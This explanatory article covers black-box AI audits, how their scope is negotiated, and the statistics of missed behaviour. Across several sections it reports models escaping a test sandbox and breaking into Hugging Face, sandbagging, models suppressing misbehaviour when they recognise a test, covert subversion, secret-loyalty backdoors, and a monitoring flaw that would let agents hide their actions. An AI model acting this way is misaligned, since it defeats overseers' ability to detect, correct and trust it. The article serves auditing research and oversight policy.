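# Limited-scope black-box audits and the discovery of hidden AI capabilities

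## What a black-box audit is and what its scope covers

An AI audit is a structured test of whether an AI system meets a set of expectations, usually about safety, fairness or the law. In a black-box audit, the auditor sends the system inputs and draws conclusions from the outputs, without seeing the model's weights (the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model responds) or its internal activity as it computes an answer. Outsiders who test commercial AI systems often have only this level of access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products.

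An audit can be narrower still if it covers only part of what the system produces. For example, an office assistant built on a language model might answer questions in writing, send email on its user's behalf, and draw charts and pictures. If auditors examine only its written answers, they may miss abilities or behaviour that a wider audit would have found.

### Kinds of access

The standard vocabulary comes from security and software testing. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, adapted it to AI and added a category of their own, "outside-the-box" access:

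- Black-box access lets the auditor design inputs, send them to the system and analyse the outputs.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside, e.g. the activity of some neurons, or the probabilities from which the model picks its next word.
- White-box access opens the whole system. The auditor can read the weights and the internal activity, compute gradients (which show how a small change in an input or a weight would change the output), and fine-tune the model, i.e. train it further.
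- Outside-the-box access is about context: source code, documentation, training data, details of deployment, the developer's own test results. Casper and colleagues also count technical help from the developer's staff.

An auditor with black-box access to the office assistant types requests and reads the replies. An auditor with outside-the-box access could also read the developer's fine-tuning examples or question the engineer who connected the assistant to the mail server.

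*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes an audit with almost purely black-box access. The auditor was itself an AI model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Its only tool was a calculator with one special function, which took an array of inputs and returned the prediction of the medical model under audit. The auditor had no access to weights, files or the network. The researchers had planted flaws in some of the models. An auditor can also learn from error messages, so when a call failed, the researchers had the tool return only the auditor's own code and the last line of the error. The rest of the message might have revealed which layer held the flaw.

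Researchers draw the lines between black-box, grey-box and white-box access differently. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, extend black-box access to include the model's raw reasoning, versions of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and the ability to switch off safety filters. They put fine-tuning on the auditor's own data under grey-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues reserve fine-tuning for something close to white-box access. Two audits called "black-box" may therefore have had very different access, so it's worth checking what the developer granted.

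### The argument that black-box access is insufficient

Casper and colleagues' main argument is that a finite number of queries can prove that a failure exists, by producing one, but cannot guarantee that none exists unless the auditor adds assumptions about how the system behaves on untested inputs. There are far too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and some failures occur only on inputs they don't guess. An obvious example is a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

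The choice of queries biases the result of a black-box audit, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the outputs on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. The auditor also can't study the parts of the system separately. If the office assistant declines to write a threatening email, for example, the refusal may come from the model or from a separate filter in front of it.

White-box access makes the search for failures more efficient. Gradients point towards inputs that will break the system, whereas a black-box auditor has to search by trial and error. Fine-tuning can bring back abilities that safety training had suppressed, sometimes with only a few new examples. White-box access can also provide evidence that a failure is absent. Casper and colleagues use the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to the user's views. A black-box auditor can only collect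 conversations in which the model did not pander. An auditor with white-box access can test whether a classifier can tell from the model's internal representations if the user claimed to be conservative or liberal. If it can't, the model probably has no information about the user's politics to pander to, and this is stronger evidence than any number of transcripts.

Whether black-box access is enough depends on the audit's purpose. In *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration accepted that inputs and outputs may be enough to determine whether an application produced unlawfully discriminatory outcomes. It also reported commenters' view that judging the misuse of advanced AI may require much more. Casper and colleagues would partly disagree even about discrimination, since a system can pass simple statistical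 tests and still reason in a biased way. That seems right, but it matters only if the audit covers the system's reasoning as well as its outcomes.

The paper also acknowledges that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones, and that the tools for interpreting a model's internals are imperfect. It is a survey and an argument, and does not include an audit of its own. It describes the state of the field as of 2024, and later tests, including the AuditBench collection of models with planted behaviours, gave mixed results.

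### Depth, scope and prior information

Depth of access is how far inside the model the auditor may look. It is easy to confuse with two other limits, the scope of the audit (which model versions, questions, output channels and methods it covers, and how much time it allows) and what the auditor is told beforehand.

Auditors' access to a model's internals, the material their brief covers, and what they are told in advance can vary independently. Auditors of an AI office assistant might have its full weights but a brief that covers only written answers. They might have no access to its internals but receive every email and picture. Or they might see only written answers but have a tip from the developer that the assistant may favour one supplier.

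*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) shows how much the last of these can matter. The researchers trained models to secretly serve a particular party under a narrow condition, then tested them with five black-box techniques at four levels of prior information. At the first three levels, where the auditors did not know whom the model served, every technique had a 0% detection rate on every trained model after the researchers checked each flagged case by hand. At the third level the auditors knew the condition that triggered the behaviour, but this did not help because they still needed to know whom the model served. Each figure rests on only 30 responses, but a rate of zero in every case is unlikely to be due to chance.

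Scope has five parts, and a gap in any of them can hide something:

- Model version. The auditors may test a version that customers never use. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change significantly in the 20 business days before release, and Brundage and colleagues that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.
- Questions. An audit that asks whether the office assistant leaks confidential files won't find out whether it favours a supplier, unless somebody stumbles on it.
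- Output channels, i.e. the separate routes by which behaviour becomes visible.
- Methods. A fixed list of prompts is one method. Long conversations, worked examples in the prompt and repeated sampling are others, as is further training where the depth of access allows it.
- Time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. With three weeks or less, they add, evaluators usually have no time to design new tests or re-run failed ones.

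Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to adjust the scope as issues emerge, which is possible only if the audit agreement allows it. A narrow scope can lead to what they call an "abstraction error", a wrong conclusion reached by examining one part in isolation and treating it as enough to judge the whole. They are mainly concerned with audits that test a model and ignore the company around it, but judging the office assistant by its written answers alone could be the same mistake on a smaller scale.

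### The output channels of a present-day system

The reply a user reads is often the last step in a longer sequence. Anthropic's *Thinking*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, gives the example of a question about the weather in Paris. The model reasons, sends a command to a weather service, receives the temperature and then writes its reply. These four steps make up one turn, and an auditor who reads only the reply sees only the last of them.

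The ordinary programming interface that businesses use to connect their software to a model exposes some channels and withholds others. In late 2026, the exposed and withheld channels were roughly as follows.

- Written answers come back in full. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the reference page for that model, lists text as its only direct form of output.
- Tool calls are structured commands by which a model makes software act, for example to send a message or change a file. The interface usually returns them, because the customer's own software often has to carry them out. There are traps, though. OpenAI offers two main interfaces for GPT-6 Astra, and one of them, Chat Completions, does not support tool calls with that model. An auditor who connects through it loses the channel without anybody having decided to exclude it.
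- Images depend on the model. GPT-6 Astra accepts them as input but produces them only through a separate image-generation tool.
- Speech also depends on the model. GPT-6 Astra does not generate any, so an assistant built on it would need another component in order to talk, and the auditors would need access to that component as well.
- Token probabilities are the chances that the model assigned to each candidate for the next word or fragment of a word. They let an auditor estimate how likely a rare answer is without waiting for it to appear. In OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* they are unavailable unless the developer sets the model's reasoning to "none", a setting that GPT-6 Astra does not have. The smaller GPT-6 Luna has it, but there the auditor gets the probabilities of a model that isn't reasoning, which may behave differently from the one that customers use.
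- Reasoning traces, the text that a model writes while it works towards an answer, mostly stay hidden.

An auditor who wants to know why a model answered as it did will look first at its reasoning. OpenAI's interface reports how many tokens the model used for reasoning but does not return the text. Developers have been able to request a summary, although JD42 complained on the company's forum, in *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, that one type of summary had started to come back empty. Google offers summaries for its Gemini models. Anthropic also returns at most a summary, written by a different model, and its recent models omit it unless the developer requests it. Several of them may refuse a request to reproduce their reasoning in the written answer.

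Access to a model's full reasoning is sometimes negotiable. AWS's *Extended thinking*, documentation from Amazon's cloud service, told customers who wanted the full reasoning of Claude 4 models to contact their account team. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes a model with public weights that puts its raw reasoning in a channel named "analysis", tool calls in "commentary" and the answer in "final". OpenAI's hosted models do not offer the raw reasoning.

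The audit of the office assistant lacks the reasoning trace and the emails for different reasons. The provider withholds the reasoning trace. The emails are tool calls, which the auditors could have read through an ordinary interface without deeper access to the model, so excluding them was a choice about scope.

### Absent, unelicited, concealed or divergent

Suppose the auditors want to know whether the office assistant can produce a fake invoice good enough to fool an accounts clerk. They make many different written requests for one and get only clumsy attempts. There are three explanations.

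A model that fails to produce a convincing invoice may lack the ability, in which case no prompt and no modest amount of further training would produce one. The ability may also be present but unelicited, because nobody tried the request, examples or amount of reasoning time that would bring it out. If one prompt in a thousand would work, an auditor who tries 300 prompts at random will miss the ability about three times in four. A third possibility is that the capability is concealed, meaning that the model has it but does not show it under test conditions, either because someone trained the model to hide it or because the model underperforms strategically. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging, and have built models that do it for a game in which other researchers try to catch them.

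All three cases produce the same transcript of clumsy invoices, so auditors cannot tell them apart from a failed search alone. More effort helps with an unelicited ability, since better prompts raise the chance of finding it, but may do nothing against concealment. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) cites growing evidence that sufficiently capable models can recognise a test and suppress misbehaviour during it, and concludes that an absence of observed failures is no longer strong evidence of robustness. If the assistant can recognise the auditors' prompts as a test, sending more of them is likely to produce the same result.

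Auditors need more than additional queries of the same kind to tell these explanations apart. Charnock and colleagues suggest that reasoning traces can help distinguish a refusal or an apparent underperformance from a true limit of ability. A version of the model without refusal training would serve a similar purpose. So would a copy of the developer's standing instructions to the model, since a rule in those instructions may have caused the failure to answer. These give auditors an extra channel, an extra version and extra information, respectively, and none requires access to the weights.

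Divergent behaviour is a separate matter, in which the assistant acts differently in different channels. For example, it declines to write a fake invoice when asked in conversation, but writes one and issues the command to send it when the same job is one step in a long email task. The model had the ability all along but need not be hiding it. Its training may have covered refusals in conversation more thoroughly than actions taken through tools. Auditors who report the refusal are right about the channel they examined, and sending more written prompts may only confirm their finding.

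## How the scope of an audit is set

In most audits of commercial AI models, the developer and the auditor negotiate the scope and write it into a private contract whose terms the public rarely sees. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on non-public information. Something can be left out at every step of the process, which runs in a rough order. The parties choose the claims to test and the model versions to test them on, agree on what the auditors may see, and set the time and methods. The auditors may ask for more during the work, and somebody edits the report at the end.

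In an unusually public example of such a negotiation, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations on 16 November 2026: Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive or undermine their developers; METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI systems; Transluce, a research lab that studies AI behaviour; and Goodfire, which analyses models' internal activity. OpenAI called the programme a first phase of "embedded assessments". *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines these as arrangements in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, typically while working in its offices. A black-box audit involves much shallower access, so the two sides go through the same steps but have less to negotiate.

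### Choosing the claims to test

A claim here is a statement about a model or a company that evidence could count for or against, such as "the assistant does not send confidential files to outsiders". OpenAI has favoured organising outside testing around claims since at least 2025, when *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* described third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about critical safety capabilities and mitigations. A later OpenAI guide to trustworthy third-party evaluations adds that a useful report specifies which claim the test set-up addresses.

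Apollo's part of the pilot concerns "subversion", meaning that a model covertly works against its developers' intentions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces the four claims that Apollo is to assess, in two stages:

1. Training did not incentivise subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) do not elicit it.
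3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

These claims need very different evidence. Checking the first requires looking at what the training rewarded. An auditor with only black-box access could work on the second by trying to provoke subversion and reporting what happened. The third is about past events, so the auditor needs records of how OpenAI's staff used the models and what the models did. To test the fourth, auditors need examples of subversive reasoning, real or staged, to run through OpenAI's monitors. The first three are claims of absence, so tests alone can't establish them.

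Apollo Research probably had a large influence on the list. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) names the same four areas and presents them as a continuation of Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI. But whoever chose the areas, Apollo is not assigned to look for anything outside them, such as a model's hidden preference for one supplier.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the different jobs of the other three assessors. METR assesses alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring. Transluce looks for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after the main stage of training. Goodfire analyses models during training runs and reports its findings primarily to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz remarks that Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair, although Goodfire also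 plans to publish some of what it learns.

A company that chooses which claims auditors check can choose easy ones. Brundage and colleagues try to prevent this by having auditors both verify the company's claims and evaluate its systems and practices against its published safety policies, the applicable regulations and industry best practice. The auditors do this for four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. They would therefore ask about addiction even if the company had made no claims about it.

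Charnock and Williams's group would base the scope of an audit on areas of the developer's work. At a minimum, they want evaluators to examine how the developer monitors and restricts the AI agents it uses internally, and whether its models are aligned. They would later widen the assessments so that evaluators can find "unknown unknowns", problems that nobody had thought to make a claim about.

Apollo Research took a similar view seven weeks before the pilot. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, published on 29 September 2026, argued for "employee-equivalent access", which is defined by comparison with a job inside the company, not by a list of claims. The pilot Apollo then accepted has what Apollo calls "scoped rules of access". According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, those rules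 limit access to agreed claims, specific models and set evaluation periods, and Apollo described the pilot as a first step towards broader rights.

Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of a security incident that summer, before the company fired him and two other safety employees. In a post quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report, he argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors have employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". A specific job lets readers see what the auditors looked for and whether they found it, but it is poorly suited to hidden behaviour because the people writing the claims have to guess in advance what might be hidden.

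### Choosing the model versions

A developer saves many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints. It also makes variants without refusal training for internal tests, and adds safeguards before release. An audit of "the model" tests one or a few of these versions. Since only the developer has the others, in practice it decides which versions auditors test.

Apollo says that until recently outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before public release. But OpenAI said in its response to a Future of Life Institute survey (*Indicator Survey Responses 02*, 2025) that it had given outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates.

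The argument over which model versions to audit intensified in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped their isolated test environment during an internal test of hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, one was a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails and another was a more capable model that OpenAI had not released.

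Apollo argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught this, because the incident arose much earlier in development. It gives three more general reasons for thinking such tests insufficient:

- Some of the worst risks may arise while the developer is using a model internally, often long before release. A misaligned model might, for example, start running copies of itself without permission inside the company, or tamper with the training of its successor.
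- Many risks depend on the procedures and controls around a model as much as on the model. An auditor can't learn by querying a checkpoint whether the company's monitors cover every place where the model runs, or what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm.
- Models can recognise tests and may behave better in them. In a post of May 2026, Apollo Research concluded from this that external evaluators need deeper access, including white-box access.

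The argument about timing is very hard to rebut. A test run after the event cannot prevent it, and the version intended for public release would have had safeguards that the escaped models lacked. But outside testers given an earlier checkpoint without safeguards might have noticed a tendency to break out of test environments, even through an ordinary black-box interface. In that case, they would have needed an earlier version of the model, and deeper access would have been helpful but not necessary. The argument also does not show that embedded evaluators would have caught the problem in time. Apollo has a stake in this argument because it wants to do this kind of work.

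Two pilots support the point about procedures and controls more directly. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about, according to Charnock and Williams's group. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, ran a similar exercise at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report, says that they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Testers of a finished model could not have found any of these vulnerabilities.

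There are several proposals for when to test. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, favours testing at intervals throughout a model's life. Its triggers for testing include when a model overtakes the previous best during training, when a model is significantly updated after release (such as with a new tool or a longer context window), and when outside discoveries let users get more out of an existing model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers outside assessment particularly valuable when a model approaches a threshold of dangerous ability or when the developer introduces a new kind of safeguard. Apollo Research proposes that third parties assess the whole later part of training. They would examine intermediate checkpoints, transcripts of the model's attempts at training tasks, the tasks and reward signals, the fine-tuning data, and the developer's response to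 warning signs.

OpenAI's pilot falls between these. OpenAI promised "selected" public and unreleased models and checkpoints for the first stage of Apollo's work. It limited the first phase of METR's alignment assessment to one training run, the largest it had done with reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for its responses). METR may sample checkpoints from that run and read its transcripts and monitoring records.

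An audit's scope includes the version of the safeguards tested, as well as the version of the model. METR and Redwood assessed OpenAI's monitoring system as it was on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was already expanding it. OpenAI later said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

### Agreeing access

After deciding what to test and on which versions, the parties have to agree what the auditors may see. Apollo's access includes relevant code and datasets, the results of reinforcement-learning runs with rewards and any available reasoning traces, and permission to query intermediate checkpoints. UA.News reports that OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of technical infeasibility, security risk or intellectual property. The company has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

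Apollo may discuss confidential matters only with employees whom OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest candidates. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) adds that the parties must keep a record of formal conversations and that the assessors work on OpenAI's equipment. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages, and that interviews with staff matter because "they help you find your blind spots".

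OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to more employees and have a way to get formal statements about things they learn informally.

In some of the arrangements, OpenAI also approves the individual members of the outside team, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine considers this incompatible with independence, though the article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. Vetting people before they handle unreleased models seems reasonable in itself, and Charnock and Williams's group recommend it as a security measure. The objection is stronger if the developer can also reject an evaluator for being too critical, and the public terms do not make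 clear what would prevent that.

Developers' main stated reasons for limits have some merit. Evaluators could carry trade secrets to a rival, especially if they work for several laboratories. A Reuters report, published by The Indian Express as *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, describes two precautions under discussion in October 2026. Employees of the laboratory would observe the evaluators at work, and an evaluator embedded at one laboratory could not work at another at the same time. Security is a less clear-cut reason for refusal. Copying sensitive material to an outside organisation creates a risk of theft, but evaluators on the premises can work under stronger physical controls, as Charnock and colleagues point out in their embedded-assessment paper. In the METR and Redwood exercise, OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, and the devices they used never left the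 building.

The paper mentions another possible motive, which is that developers may worry that evaluators will uncover improprieties and expose the company to legal or reputational damage. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, observe that evaluators also need to keep their unpublished test questions from the developer, or the tests lose their value.

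A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what laboratories regard as crucial intellectual property. This difficulty remains even if everyone acts in good faith. Apollo's first claim is an example. The reward signals and training tasks are the best evidence of what training incentivised, but they are probably also among the things OpenAI would least like a competitor to see.

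Brundage and colleagues deal with this partly by having auditors state how much assurance an audit gives, using four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. At the highest level, they can rule out materially significant deception by the company. The first level corresponds to the best current practice, and the paper recommends the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The paper describes the third and fourth as not yet feasible. For especially sensitive material, it suggests showing the original on site to only part of the audit team, or using AI to summarise it.

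Charnock and Williams's group propose more concretely that evaluators should see what the developer's own employees see when they carry out similar risk assessments, or what its senior alignment researchers see. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised something close to this, "employee-like access", in September 2026. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's voluntary pilot and thinks the assessors are well chosen, but he concludes that the pilot doesn't fulfil that promise. Transluce said at the outset that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

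### Fixing the time and methods

Apollo is sending six people for four months, far more than the earlier pilots had. The METR and Redwood exercise used one researcher from each organisation for about three weeks.

The investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows how limited time can affect the methods investigators use. Researchers from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had far too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote afterwards that the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The investigators had access to confidential transcripts but, as Charnock and Williams's group note, couldn't query the model involved, which a black-box auditor can always do.

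Evaluators more often get to choose the methods. Within the selected training run and the agreed resources, METR is to set its own priorities and decide which searches, analyses and elicitation experiments to try. In a footnote quoted by Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged that the scope would be "less expansive" than METR had outlined in an October 2026 proposal. In that proposal, METR had asked, ideally, for access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have. Freedom to choose methods is less useful when the material is narrow, because METR's researchers can run any new search they devise only on that one training run.

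Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures and criteria rather than only validate tests the company has already picked. Charnock and Williams's group argues for continuous assessment, since models and safeguards change quickly and evaluators need to check whether a fix still works. Where that isn't feasible, it would accept periodic reviews of flexible length, with extra investigations after serious incidents, only as an interim arrangement.

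### Asking for more access

The parties agree on the scope before anyone knows what the audit will find, so evaluators are likely to want something that nobody anticipated. The Hugging Face investigators initially had two days at OpenAI. After they pointed out gaps in the data, the investigation grew to six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, so stopping after the original two days would have left them with a less complete record. They later praised the access that OpenAI ultimately provided.

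In this case OpenAI agreed. Proposals differ on what should happen when a developer is unwilling. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to adjust the scope, and they tie access to that scope and to the assurance level. Charnock and Williams's group say that when evaluators ask for something further, the developer should either supply it or give them its specific reasons for refusing. The developer would still make the decision, but the evaluators could take serious or unresolved concerns to the company's board and, if that failed, to a government body.

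Apollo's agreement with OpenAI gives it a different kind of leverage, because it lets Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency" and regards it as essential to the pilot. If OpenAI refuses a request for more access, Apollo can tell the public.

Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo's research chief, Alex Meinke, complained on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of Apollo's assessment as one part of one model's training. TechCrunch reported the complaint on 4 December, according to Infobae. Outside experts told TechCrunch that the restriction would keep Apollo from credibly judging whether OpenAI's systems act on their creators' objectives. In a memo, researchers at Nightingale called the access insufficient and predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

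Mark Chen, who heads research at OpenAI, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access the company planned to give. He wrote that he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while the talks were still open. He said the evaluators have OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, along with its transcripts, its monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo can request more. Infobae attributes the last point to Chen, but N1's *AI istraživači tvrde da im OpenAI ograničava provjeru sigurnosti njegovih modela*, a Bosnian report, attributes it to Meinke. Neither report suggests that the other side denied it. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, also defended the company, saying it had put safety into practice and not only into words.

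Neither side publicly identified a request that OpenAI had refused, and OpenAI did not specify which part of Meinke's statement was inaccurate. The two sides may mostly agree on the facts. Reinforcement learning is one stage of training, so the largest reinforcement learning run is both a very large body of evidence and one part of one model's training. Elbadil's *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* (2026) reports that a member of OpenAI's technical staff replied that the "part" was the entire training run of a forthcoming frontier model. That would strengthen OpenAI's case, but the report is brief and the other accounts of the dispute don't confirm it.

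What Apollo can assess depends on whether the restriction applies to the whole pilot or only to its first stage. If it covers the whole pilot, Apollo can provide some evidence on whether training incentivised subversion in that run, and it can test the resulting checkpoints. It cannot assess whether models attempted subversion during internal use, because training transcripts don't show what a model did later in the company's own work. Nightingale's prediction would then look right for at least that claim.

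If the restriction covers only the first stage, OpenAI's reply is much stronger. The plan always had two stages, and Apollo intends to publish a separate report on training incentives, so starting with one very large run would be sensible. Chen's reference to "initial" access fits this reading. But Meinke referred to the full scope, and OpenAI's own announcement had promised Apollo selected models, in the plural, and named a single run only for METR. Both fit a restriction on the whole audit. The talks were still going on in early December, so the eventual scope may be wider than either side described.

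### Editing the report

Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on the other three claims. Its terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, allow OpenAI to request redactions of confidential information, including evidence that supports Apollo's conclusions. OpenAI may not request redactions just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

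A stricter rule applies to conversations with employees. Apollo can't publish what it learns in them unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. If OpenAI declines to attest to this and Apollo finds no record of it, Apollo must leave it out of the report. Apollo may still say that OpenAI declined to attest and explain how this limits its conclusions.

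These terms are more generous than those of the METR and Redwood exercise in the summer, when OpenAI received a full 61-page internal report and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so, although they expected more transparency in future.

Editorial control was still in dispute that autumn. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as recently as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October Anthropic's position towards some evaluators appeared to have changed. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications. With new firms it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports. OpenAI said that it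 does not seek approval over the full text, that it routinely redacts confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

Charnock and Williams's group would give the developer a narrowly defined right to redact. The evaluator would keep editorial control and indicate whether any redaction is material to the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors and send the unredacted report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. A public letter with more than 200 signatories also calls for evaluators to have control over their findings, broad access, and protection against retaliation.

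Rules of this kind may not stop evaluators from being cautious of their own accord. METR and Redwood revised the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after feedback from OpenAI. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, nothing important to their conclusions was removed. But they also said that their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting were shaped by a worry that developers might stop inviting outside evaluators in after serious incidents if the report was too uncomfortable.

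### What the law requires

Legislators and regulators have begun to require outside assessment, but they let the parties decide much of its scope. Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to ensuring that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". The code also sets a guideline of 20 business days for most evaluations. The passage that Charnock and colleagues quote does not list the model versions or internal records that evaluators must see.

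An Illinois law of 2026, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to retain a third party every year for an independent audit of their compliance with the law. They must also publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of their safeguards. On this wording, the annual audit can be quite different from a search for hidden behaviour. An auditor might confirm, without querying a company's models, that the company has published a framework with the required contents.

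The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading AI executives signed in September 2026, includes independent evaluation among its four measures. OpenAI cited its commitments under the accord when it announced the pilot. The one-page accord does not say how companies should conduct the evaluations, so OpenAI and each of its assessors had to work out the terms themselves.

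## What can be inferred when some outputs are left out

Suppose the auditors of the office assistant examine only its written answers and find nothing wrong. How much they have learned depends on how many tests they ran and how often a fault would show up in written answers if the assistant had one. It also depends on whether the outputs they left out would have revealed anything that the written answers could not.

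### Sampling within one channel

If a behaviour appears with probability p in each independent test of a channel, n tests will all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of finding it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A hypothetical assistant sometimes leaks confidential files to outsiders. At rates chosen for illustration, it offers to leak a file in 0.1% of written tests and actually leaks one in 20% of tests where it can send email through a tool call. Auditors who run 300 written tests have a 26% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, while auditors who run 10 email tests have an 89% chance. A 95% chance requires 2,995 written tests or 14 email tests.

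When the tests find nothing, the same formula gives an upper limit on the rate. The auditors solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p, the rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the answer is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean written tests, the 95% upper limit is about 1%. The true rate in the example is a tenth of that, so the limit is correct but not very informative. The rule is rough for small samples. Ten clean tests give a limit of 30% by the rule and 26% by the exact calculation.

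*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces limits of this kind to work by Clopper and Pearson in 1934. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) notes that safety claims in clinical trials often rest on the same kind of evidence, an absence of observed harm.

The limit applies only to the channel and conditions that the auditors tested. They ran no email tests, so n is zero for email and (1 − p)ⁿ equals 1 whatever p is. A leak rate of 0%, 20% or 100% in email fits their evidence equally well. They could extend the limit to email only by adding an assumption. For example, assuming that leaks are at most five times as common in email as in writing would give a limit of 5%. In the example, leaks are 200 times as common in email, so that assumption would be badly wrong, and the auditors could not detect the error from their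 300 transcripts.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the calculation to sets of test prompts for AI models. A clean result on 520 prompts, the size of a public set called AdvBench, puts an upper bound of 0.57% on the harm rate, and a clean result on 2,100 prompts lowers the bound to 0.14%. Kaur argues that such tests are useful, because for a harm that occurs 1% of the time, 299 prompts are enough to keep the risk of wrongly certifying the model below 5%. For very rare harms, no practical set is large enough. Kaur also points out that the rate depends on the testing procedure and the scoring rule as well as the model, so a stricter grader can change it even if the model stays the same.

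Kaur also calculates how far a clean result should change an auditor's mind, by comparing the probability of a clean result if the model has the fault with the probability if it doesn't. Suppose the auditors start out thinking there is a 50% chance that the assistant leaks files. Suppose also that a harmless assistant would never fail either kind of test. With the rates above, 300 clean written tests would lower the probability that the assistant leaks files to 43%. Ten clean email tests would instead lower it to about 10%. If a leaky assistant never failed a written test, the probability would stay at 50% however many written tests the auditors ran.

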